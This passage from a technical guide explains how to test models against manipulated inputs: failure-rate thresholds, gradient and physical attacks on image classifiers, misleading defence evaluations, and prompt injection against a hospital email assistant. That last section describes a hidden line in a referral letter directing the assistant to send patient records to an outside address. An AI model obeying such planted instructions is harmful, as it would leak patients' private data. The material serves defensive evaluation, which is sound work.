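The company could then change the system instead of the model. An intruder who can edit the hospital's image files could replace a patient's X-ray with a healthy person's, and a more robust classifier would not prevent this. If the scanner signed each image cryptographically and the classifier rejected images without a valid signature, editing an image and replacing it would both become harder. The company should write a separate claim for this safeguard. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy AI, Srivastava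 (2026) gives a comparable claim for an AI agent that handles refunds: a check on the server rejects any refund above the limit, whatever the model writes.

A company does not have to promise that its system will withstand the strongest known attack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* takes this view of clinical models but holds that deploying them without any adversarial evaluation is unacceptable.

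### Setting the threshold from the harm

Srivastava splits the expected loss from a kind of failure into three factors:

E[L] = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | H, F]

Here P(F) is the probability of a failure, P(H | F) is the probability that a failure leads to harm despite the safeguards, and E[S | H, F] is the average severity of that harm. If the hospital chooses one kind of harm and decides how much of it to tolerate, it can calculate the highest failure rate it can accept.

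Suppose the classifier correctly flags 450 pneumothoraces a year. If a flag is lost, the radiologist still reads the X-ray, but later. Suppose this delay causes serious harm in 1 of 50 cases and the hospital will tolerate one such harm in ten years, or 0.1 a year. It can then accept 0.1 ÷ 0.02 = 5 lost flags a year, which is 1.1% of 450 and close to the 1% in the claim. If no radiologist read the unflagged X-rays, a lost flag might cause serious harm in 1 of 5 cases, and the threshold would have to fall to about 0.1%.

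The result depends heavily on the "1 in 50" figure, and the hospital needs clinical evidence for it. Srivastava asks for separate evidence for each factor and doesn't present the formula as a validated forecasting model.

The calculation doesn't work for attacks, because nobody knows how often they will happen and an attacker who succeeds once will probably try again. The hospital can instead estimate how much damage one attack campaign could do. An intruder who altered every X-ray for a week would alter about nine that had a flagged pneumothorax, and at a 5% success rate would remove less than one flag on average. This assumes that the intruder doesn't target particular patients. An intruder who wanted to harm one patient might find that patient's X-ray among the vulnerable 5%.

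Asking people what error rate they would accept is quicker but less informative. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* describes an informal poll of 44 staff in a Danish radiology department about knee osteoarthritis. On average, they would accept an error rate of 6.8% from AI and 11.3% from people. Their answers varied widely, and the questions didn't distinguish missed disease from false alarms.

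That distinction can change whether a product passes. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports that in one emergency department, 99.7% of the X-rays that an AI system cleared of pneumothorax were free of it. But only 4 of the 346 patients' X-rays showed a pneumothorax, and the system missed one of them. A test that only set a minimum for the first figure could have passed this system even though it missed a quarter of the cases.

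### How many X-rays the test needs

A test that finds no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability equals 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact bound for small medical trials in which no patient has had a side effect. Drug-safety specialists call the approximation the "rule of 3", according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

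With n = 299 the exact bound is just below 1%, and with 298 it is just above. The 95% describes the test procedure: if the true rate were 1% or more, a run of 299 clean trials would happen less than 5% of the time. The exact bound gives the clean-trial numbers in this table, and the same binomial calculation gives the numbers for a test with one failure:

| To show a failure rate below | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
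|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The company decides to test 299 X-rays that show a pneumothorax and that the graphics processor flags. The platform part requires the scanner's chip to flag all 299 too. The attack part, which has a looser threshold of 5%, allows the listed attacks to remove at most 8 flags.

A product that barely meets the 1% threshold will usually fail this test. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure, and even at 0.1% the chance is 74%. A company that expects an occasional failure should plan a larger test from the start. Extending the test to 473 trials after seeing one lost flag in the first 299 would invalidate the calculation, which assumes the number of trials was fixed in advance. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses a different kind of bound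 that stays valid however often the tester looks at the results, but it needs somewhat more trials.

Trying several versions creates a similar problem. If ten versions each lose exactly 1% of flags and the company tests each on a fresh set of 299 X-rays, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes the usual correction when several bounds must hold together, which is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them. Each of the ten versions would then need 528 clean trials.

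The 299 trials must also be independent. According to the same paper on financial documents, treating pages from one bank statement as separate trials can greatly understate the uncertainty. Five X-rays of one patient raise the same problem, so the company uses one X-ray per patient.

Finding enough patients may be the hardest part. At the rate of 21 pneumothoraces in 940 examinations, the company would need about 13,400 consecutive examinations to collect 299, and more to collect 299 that the classifier flags. The company could instead search hospital archives for known cases, but these have to resemble the cases the product will be used on. The cleared triage tool's test included 139 positive X-rays. Even if the tool had flagged them all, the test would have shown only that it misses fewer than 2.1% of positives.

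The mix of cases matters even when the total is large enough. Suppose a test contains 270 X-rays from fixed machines with no lost flags and 30 from portable scanners with 3 lost flags. The overall loss is 1%, but if half of the hospital's X-rays come from portable scanners, the expected loss in use is 5%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends re-weighting test results in this way when the mix of test cases differs from the mix in operation. A US federal rule on radiology triage software, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, requires confidence intervals or similar measures of uncertainty, and separate analyses for factors such as imaging equipment.

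Random testing becomes impractical for very low failure rates. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that showing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. As an alternative, the paper suggests proving mathematically that most inputs are safe and testing only the rest. If the proof covered 99.9% of operation, about three million failure-free runs on the remaining 0.1% would be enough. Both calculations assume that the tester knows exactly how often each input occurs in use.

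### Why the bound does not cover an attacker

The 3/n rule assumes that inputs arrive at random, but an attacker looks for inputs that make the system fail. Suppose version 2.3 misses every pneumothorax when a small white square appears in the corner of the X-ray. None of the 299 test X-rays has such a square, so the classifier passes, but an attacker who knows about the square can add it and succeed every time.

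Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed this on a task simple enough to analyse. They trained a neural network to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3, in a space with 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, so its error rate was below about 1.5 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. They then searched along the sphere from ordinary points for errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest errors they found were 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

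In high-dimensional spaces, errors can be extremely rare and still lie close to almost every point. For the inner sphere, the largest possible average distance to the nearest error is about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d, where μ is the error rate, d is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 500 dimensions and one error in 100, this distance is about 0.10. Reducing errors to one in a million only increases it to about 0.21. The formula applies to spheres and cannot predict a distance for X-rays, but the search shows that a system can pass millions of random trials and still have errors that an attacker finds easily.

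Random sampling is still useful in attack tests. If the company fixes its attack methods in advance and applies them to 299 randomly chosen X-rays, it can estimate how often those methods would succeed on new X-rays. The 5% in the claim refers to this success rate. It doesn't apply to a method that isn't on the list, or to a listed method run with 10,000 search steps instead of 1,000.

### What robustness can cost in accuracy

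Changes that make a classifier more robust can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Conversely, Tamponi and colleagues note that batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling values inside a network, improves accuracy but makes some models more vulnerable to attack. A defence may also improve robustness only slightly. Pal and colleagues used adversarial training, in which they retrained a classifier on altered X-rays with their correct labels. Its AUROC on redrawn X-rays rose from 0.444 to 0.536, compared with 0.799 for the original classifier on unaltered ones.

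Whether hardening a classifier is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attack removes 60% of flags from the ordinary version of the invented classifier and 5% from a hardened version, but the hardened version loses 2% of flags even without an attack. The hardened version would then lose nine of the 450 flags in a normal year and keep about five more than the ordinary version in each week of attack. The hospital would benefit only if attackers altered its X-rays for about two weeks a year or more.

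Accuracy and robustness can improve together. They did in the sphere experiment, because the only way to move errors much further away was to make fewer of them. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues leave open whether this holds for real images, so the company has to measure both for each version it considers.

It could also keep more flags by lowering the cut-off score, but this would cause more false alarms. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* cites a Danish study in which similar software caught 99.1% of abnormal chest X-rays but correctly cleared only 28.0% of normal ones. A triage tool that flags almost three-quarters of normal X-rays does little to shorten the queue, and the claim's 15% limit on false alarms rules it out.

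## Testing models against manipulated inputs

The company in the X-ray example claims that a fixed list of attacks removes fewer than 5% of its classifier's flags. If the attacks on the list are weak, that claim is easy to satisfy but worthless. The tester's main job is therefore to choose attacks that expose the failures a capable attacker would find.

### The search for the worst input

An attack test is a search problem. The threat model fixes the set S of changes δ that the attacker may make to an input x whose correct label is y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as:

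max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

L is the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. A common choice is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The attack uses the loss only to guide its search, and it succeeds when the model fails in the way the robustness claim describes.

A classifier fails when it assigns the wrong label. A detector, which locates objects in an image, can fail by missing an object or by reporting one that isn't there. A scoring model fails when manipulation moves its score across the threshold for action. For example, a fraudster wants a payment's fraud score to fall below the bank's cut-off. The changes a test should permit also differ between models. The fraudster can choose the amount and time of a payment but can't change the age of a stolen account, so the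 test must not change that field.

### Searching with gradients

An attacker with the model's weights can compute the gradient of the loss, written ∇ₓL. For each pixel, it gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss, and how quickly. The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by the full limit ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

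A toy classifier for images with two pixels flags an image if its score, 2a − b − 60, is above zero, where a and b are the brightness values of the pixels. An image with a = 100 and b = 120 scores 20, so the classifier flags it. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps can lower a to 92 and raise b to 128. The score falls to −4, and the classifier no longer flags the image. If the limit were 6 steps, the lowest score the attacker could reach would be 2, so no permitted change could remove the flag.

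One step is enough here because the best direction is the same for every image. In a neural network it changes as the image changes, so testers take many small steps. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD):

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The tester starts from the original image or a random permitted image near it, computes the gradient there, and moves each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any pixel past its limit back to the limit. With α = 2 and ε = 8, pixel a in the toy image would go from 100 to 98, 96, 94 and 92, and then stay at 92. The tester repeats this for a set number of steps, keeps any image that makes the model fail, and starts again from other random points in case the search got stuck.

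Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no other attack that used only gradients would do much better. They also used PGD to produce the altered images for adversarial training, which is still the basis of most models that resist attacks well in tests.

### Attacks that need less access

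| Attack | What the attacker needs | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | The model's weights | Follows the gradient of the loss |
| Query-only search | Permission to send inputs and read scores | Tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss |
| Transferred attack | A similar model | Runs a gradient search on the similar model and uses the result on the target |
| Physical attack | Access to the scene that the camera records | Puts a printed patch or poster there, often designed on a similar model |

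Query-only attacks also exist for services that return a label without a score, though they usually need more queries.

Attacks prepared on one model and transferred to another tend to be weaker than attacks prepared on the target itself. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on altered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. The network classified 46% of the altered images correctly when the attacker had its weights, and 64% when the attacker had to prepare the images on another model. A provider has its model's weights and should use them in testing, even if it expects attackers not to have them, because the weights may not stay secret and a test without them could then overstate the model's robustness.

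Physical attacks have to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so attackers optimise the printed pattern for its average effect over many simulated views. With a patch, the attacker may change the pixels inside a small area by any amount, instead of changing every pixel slightly. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its printed signs consistently fooled a car's sign recognition in real driving, although the attackers had no access to the car's model.

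### Why an attack test gives only an upper bound

True robust accuracy depends on every permitted change to an input, but an attack test tries only a tiny share of them. Adding more attacks, however strong, can therefore only lower the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged.

Suppose a classifier gets 18 of 20 X-rays right. Attack A makes it fail on 6 of those 18, and attack B makes it fail on 5, including 3 of the same X-rays. Robust accuracy is 12 out of 20, or 60%, under A alone and 65% under B alone. Together the attacks cause failures on 8 X-rays, leaving 10 out of 20 correct, or 50%. The tester should report 50%, because an attacker can try both. The attack success rate is 8 out of 18, or 44%, if the tester counts only the X-rays that the classifier got right before the attacks.

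Testing a model with only one attack, even a strong one, can miss images that other attacks would break. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces an attack that changes only a few pixels and compares it with the standard set of such attacks. In a November 2026 experiment across 13 CIFAR-10 test configurations, the new attack broke 455 images that the standard set missed, while the standard set broke 263 that the new attack missed.

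Testing more images doesn't solve this problem. It reduces the sampling error described earlier, but an attack that misses a weakness in 20 X-rays will probably miss it in 20,000. A mathematical proof can supply a lower bound on robust accuracy to complement the upper bound from attacks. For one model that recognises handwritten digits, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a robust accuracy of 93.96% under attack, and a proof guaranteed at least 93.32%. For most models, the gap between the two bounds is unknown.

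### How tests mislead

A defence can defeat a gradient search by making the gradient useless, without making the model more robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, while staying within each defence's own threat model.

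"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three ways that defences deprive attackers of a useful gradient, and a way around each. Some defences clean the image with an operation that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. Because the cleaned image is almost the same as the original, the attacker can run the whole defence but compute the gradient as if the cleaning step had changed nothing. Other defences add randomness, so each run gives a different gradient, and the attacker averages over many runs. A third group passes the image through a long chain of computations that makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can get around this by searching only among images that the chain leaves unchanged.

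Rounding can also interfere with testing when it isn't intended as a defence. The scanner's INT8 version of the X-ray classifier rounds numbers throughout, so a naive gradient search on it could fail. The company can instead run the search on the FP32 version and then test the altered images on the scanner.

Very high scores can hide gradients too. If the correct label leads by 200 points, a computer using FP32 rounds its probability to exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero. Dividing all the scores by 100 cuts the lead to 2 and the probability to 0.88. The model's predictions stay the same, but the attacker now has a gradient to follow. Croce and Hein avoid the problem with a loss that divides the correct label's lead over its nearest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Scores of 300, 100 and 50 give the same ratio, 0.8, as scores of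 3, 1 and 0.5.

They combined two gradient searches, one with each loss, with an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label and a query-only random search. They called the combination AutoAttack. This table shows its results for the network of Mądry and colleagues and for two defences from 2020, by Pang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues. The figures are accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent:

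| Test | Mądry | Pang | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.14 | 93.52 | 79.28 |
| Gradient search, cross-entropy loss | 44.75 | 89.48 | 39.99 |
| Gradient search, ratio loss | 44.28 | 0.00 | 32.34 |
| Smallest-change search | 44.75 | 0.00 | 79.28 |
| Random search | 53.10 | 35.82 | 20.44 |
| All four combined | 44.04 | 0.00 | 18.50 |
| Defence's own paper | 47.04 | 31.40 | 52.40 |

The first model's results are similar under all the gradient-based attacks, which is reassuring. A tester who used only the cross-entropy search on Pang's model would have reported 89% robust accuracy when the true figure was 0%. On Xiao's model, random search did better than every gradient-based attack, which should not happen because those attacks had more information.

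Athalye and colleagues list this as one of five warning signs that something is wrong with the attack:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with them.
- An attacker who may change the image without limit still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds failures where gradient search finds none.
- A larger limit doesn't raise the success rate.

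The check with unlimited changes takes little effort, since an attacker who can replace the whole image should always succeed. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of models that read marks on ballots, reports that one model was still right on 16% of ballot images after a many-step attack with no limit on the change, when the figure should have been 0%. The researchers concluded that the model's gradients were hidden, and then refined the attack.

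A test can be unsound even when no warning signs appear. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers for treating the five warning signs of hidden gradients as a conclusive test. Defences that inject random noise into a network can hide gradients without showing any of these signs.

Tests also overstate a model's robustness when the search for an adversarial input stops too early or takes steps of the wrong size. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size often stalls after a few steps, so a high step count is weak evidence of a thorough search. Their version starts with large steps and halves the step size when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss. Software faults also make tests less reliable. *AttackBench* (2024) compared gradient attacks using the same number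 of queries and found implementation problems that kept many of them from finding better solutions, or from running at all.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

The hardest mistake to avoid is using an attack that isn't tailored to the defence. Suppose the X-ray company adds a second model that rejects suspicious images. An attack on the classifier alone may produce images that the second model catches, which makes the defence look strong. An adaptive attack searches for an image that fools both models. Zhang and colleagues note that two researchers used adaptive attacks to evade all ten detection methods they tested.

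Attempts to adapt an attack to a defence don't always expose the defence's weaknesses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose inventors had already attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. The inventor of a defence is badly placed to test it, because they have to rule out every attack, and one successful attack refutes the defence. An outside tester with time to study the defence provides better evidence.

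Defences that use randomness need particular care to test. In diffusion purification, an image generator adds noise to the input and then reconstructs it to try to remove the attacker's changes. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART*, a review of testing methods with its own testing software, that the apparent robustness of this defence collapsed when researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough random runs. Taking a majority vote over several runs did not prevent this. Talluri suggests at least 50 runs for such defences.

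AI agents have begun to automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues held could not be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the paper and code for a defence and asked for images that defeat it. The defences were 51 working implementations from research code and 24 simplified ones from a training course. In the later conference version, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the research ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the research ones, and the newer Opus 4 broke 30%. Today's agents are considerably stronger than either. It is therefore becoming hard to justify a threat model that assumes few people have the skill to attack a particular defence.

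In the same project, the researchers could get the code to run for only 46 of 211 suitable defences with public code. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. The researchers don't suggest that the other papers are wrong, but auditors and buyers can't check a defence if its code won't run.

### A procedure for the tester

The X-ray company can turn these lessons into a procedure:

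1. Run the classifier on unaltered inputs. Errors here already count against robust accuracy.
2. Run gradient searches with at least two losses and several random starts.
3. Run a query-only search and transferred attacks.
4. Study the defence and write an attack against it, or hire someone to do so.
5. Look for the five warning signs. If one appears, repair the attack and run it again.
6. Confirm that each successful input is within the permitted set and that the failure occurs in the deployed system.
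7. Count an input as broken if any attack broke it, and report the number of steps, restarts and queries.

The company should develop its attacks on one set of X-rays, freeze the list, and then run it on the 299 fresh X-rays in its test plan. Adjusting the attacks to those 299 would bias the result. To support the 5% claim with 95% confidence, the attacks may remove at most 8 of the 299 flags.

### The public benchmarks

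Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 because many published defences had turned out to be weak. It has no settings to adjust, so a researcher can't weaken the test by choosing poor ones. They ran it on 49 defended models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

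AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models defended against small changes to their inputs. Its organisers also accept adaptive attacks, partly to stop people from designing defences that only resist AutoAttack. They restrict which kinds of model may enter because they think a standard test is accurate only for some. Even for those models, the test can miss failures. Talluri cites a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

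*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones in July 2026. This table shows the most robust model on each test. CIFAR-100 has 100 kinds of object, compared with ten in CIFAR-10, while ImageNet has 1,000 and uses larger photographs.

| Test and limit on the change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Best ordinary model on unaltered images |
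|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 brightness steps per pixel | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per pixel | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per pixel | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

All three records and the newest model on the leaderboard date from 2024, so the leaderboard shows no improvement in 2025 or the first half of 2026. Progress over the longer term has been substantial. On the first of these tests, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues had 44% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best model that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 had just under 60%. The current record holder still fails on about a quarter of tiny photographs when an attacker makes changes that most people would hardly notice.

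The last column overstates how much accuracy models lose when they are made robust, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design, but 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model.

Buyers can also use the records to judge sales claims. If a supplier advertises 95% robust accuracy on a task like ImageNet with a similar limit, either the supplier has made a major scientific advance or the test was weak.

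### Attacks on cars in use

A model's failure rate can differ greatly from that of the product that uses it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published sticker attacks that hide a sign from a detector on four recent car models from leading US brands. They prepared each attack on two public detectors, stuck the patterns on stop signs and 25 mph signs, and drove past at 5 mph in an empty rooftop car park. Some of the cars recognised only one kind of sign, so they tested 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, three times each.

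Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of attacks moved from one model to another. The two that worked involved stop signs and the same car, and they succeeded on all three runs. The other 28 combinations failed every time.

The researchers suspected that the cars' memory was one reason. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it. After the researchers showed a sign for one second and hid it for a minute, these cars still displayed it at the right place. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance at each, it succeeds 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The memory also makes it easier to get a car to detect a false sign, because a single success is enough. With a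 50% chance at each of the ten moments, a false sign would appear 99.9% of the time.

When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to include memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from the reported 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. But memory can't fully explain the road test results, because the only car without it resisted all six attacks and the car that failed had it.

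The 6.67% average is also a poor measure of the risk to any one driver. An attacker doesn't choose a combination at random, and two of the six attacks on the vulnerable car's stop-sign function worked every time. An attack that failed in all three runs could still have a success rate of up to 63%, by the calculation used earlier for failure rates. The study shows that published attacks often don't work on commercial cars, and that a maker has to test the whole car to find out which ones do.

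### Are small changes the wrong thing to test?

The benchmarks allow each pixel to change by only a few brightness steps, although Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found no compelling case of a real attacker who needed unnoticeable changes. Their objection still applies to traffic signs but is weaker for AI services that answer questions about pictures, because the attacks by Zhang and colleagues depended on pictures that looked ordinary to a person.

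Defenders of these tests also reply that small changes expose a general weakness. If a change of a few brightness steps can alter a model's answer, they argue, the model must be relying on patterns that people don't use, and other changes may disturb those patterns too. The RobustBench paper cites studies in which models trained to resist small changes also coped better with kinds of change absent from their training.

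The evidence only partly supports this reply. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training doesn't carry over from one threat model to another. Talluri reports that leading models' robustness to the worst kind of change is 23.5 percentage points below their average across several kinds. Talluri also cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks on which the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) studied robust ImageNet models, 17 of them from RobustBench, and found that resistance to small changes doesn't make a model sort images as people do.

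Failing a small-change test is therefore more informative than passing one. If changes of a few brightness steps remove most of the X-ray classifier's flags, the classifier does not meet the company's claim, because no radiologist would read those X-rays differently. The company learns this without paying a radiologist to check every altered image. If the classifier passes, the company still has to test it against patches, shifted images and the redrawn X-rays that defeated other chest classifiers.

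## Testing language-model systems against hostile instructions

An attacker can often manipulate a language model just by writing down what they want it to do, without having to search for a misleading change to the input, as they would with an image classifier. Suppose the hospital in the X-ray example also runs an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads referral letters that arrive by email, looks up patients' records, books appointments and answers the referring doctors. Someone sends a letter with a line of white text on a white background, asking it to send a patient's records to an outside address. The hospital's staff don't see the line, but the assistant processes it with the rest of the letter and may follow the instruction.

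This is a prompt injection. It can work because the model receives the developer's instructions, the request from staff and the letter as one stream of text. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to follow instructions from only some of them, but nothing besides this training enforces the distinction. Databases had a similar weakness. Programmers dealt with it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Current language models have no equally firm separation.

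Hostile instructions can do more harm when a language model can use tools. A chatbot that only writes text can mislead its reader, but an agent with access to email can also send out confidential records before anyone has read its answer. A test therefore has to cover the whole system and check its actions as well as its text.

### Users and third parties

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden, from prompt injections, in which a third party tries to turn the system against its user. The draft standard prEN 18282 defines prompt injection more broadly, to include both direct and indirect forms, so the parties to a contract should specify which attacks they mean. Below, prompt injection refers only to attacks by third parties.

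Attacks by users and attacks by third parties need separate tests because the attackers have different opportunities. A user sees every answer and can rephrase the request until something works. A third party usually can't see the conversation, but can send a letter containing the same hostile instructions to a thousand hospitals.

Good results against prompt injection don't mean that a model will reliably refuse malicious requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports pre-release tests, the model performed about as well as or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt-injection test. But when it worked as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

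### From a map of the system to a test

The tester starts by listing everything the assistant reads and who can put text there:

| What the assistant reads | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The developer |
| Requests | Hospital staff |
| Referral letters and attachments | Anyone who knows the email address |
| Patients' records | Staff, and anyone whose letter staff have copied into a record |

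The last row is easy to overlook because an instruction in a letter can end up in a patient's record and take effect months later, when the assistant looks up that patient for another reason.

The assistant can read any record, book and cancel appointments, and send email to any address. Anthropic considers prompt injection especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and take actions, because an attacker can then steal the data.

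The tester then defines the harmful outcomes precisely enough for a program to detect them, such as "a message containing patient data goes to an address outside the hospital's directory". Each outcome becomes the goal of one or more scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful scenario format from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI laboratories and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Each scenario specified an ordinary task for the agent, a place where an attacker could plant text, a harmful action and the criteria for success.

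The harmful actions resembled the agent's normal work. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The hospital's equivalent would be a referral silently dropped from the urgent list, which a test that checked only for stolen records would miss.

The tester also needs several kinds of attacker. A fixed collection of known attacks takes few resources to run, but a model that resists all of them can still fail against a new one. Automated attackers, such as Gray Swan's Shade, use earlier results to improve their attacks. People contribute ideas that the software doesn't produce, and their skill seems to matter more than their number. Of the competition's 464 participants, four each wrote a family of near-identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios.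 The largest of these families worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

After fixing a weakness, the developer has to run the old attacks again and let the attackers adapt to the fix. One failed rerun is poor evidence that the fix worked, because language models don't always respond to the same input in the same way. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, and many failed the second time. An attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing in one rerun, but only about a 3% chance of failing in all of five independent reruns.

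### What public tests have found

Dziemian and colleagues collected 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. The table shows results for two of these models alongside newer models' results from the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic published in September 2026. The Anthropic figures are for models that reason before answering and have no extra safeguards against prompt injection.

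| Test | Attempts | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human competition | About 12,000 | Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 |
| Human competition | About 19,600 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 37 of 37 |
| Coding, Shade | 200 per scenario | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Coding, Shade | 200 per scenario | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 per scenario | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
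| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 per scenario | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by screen, Shade | 200 per scenario | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing, attacks by professionals | 10 per scenario | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |

Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks than the weaker one. On the same 40 scenarios, the success rate against Opus 5 was under 3% with the weaker version and over 90% with the stronger one. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the weaker version but worse against the stronger one. A success rate depends on both the model and the attacker, so a buyer can't interpret it without knowing which attacker was used.

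Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to one-step attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less. But this bound holds only for attackers no more skilled than the participants, and the two versions of Shade show how much skill can matter.

Results also differ between settings. VentureBeat reports that attackers failed in all 200 attempts against the earlier Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, but had a 78.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts when the model operated a computer through its screen. The table shows the opposite pattern for Fable 5.1. The hospital can't assume that either result applies to an assistant that reads letters.

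Gray Swan has turned attacks from its competitions into a fixed benchmark for comparing laboratories' models. In the September results, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 and a 9.2% chance against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. For most other models, the chance was between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't exact, because some companies' public services may include safeguards that others lack. Scores from different editions aren't comparable either. Opus 5's figure rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and hundreds of attacks.

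### One attempt and many

If each of n independent attempts has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This gives the earlier figure of 63% for 100 attempts with a 1% chance each. A system advertised as blocking 99% of attacks may therefore be one that an attacker who keeps trying will probably beat.

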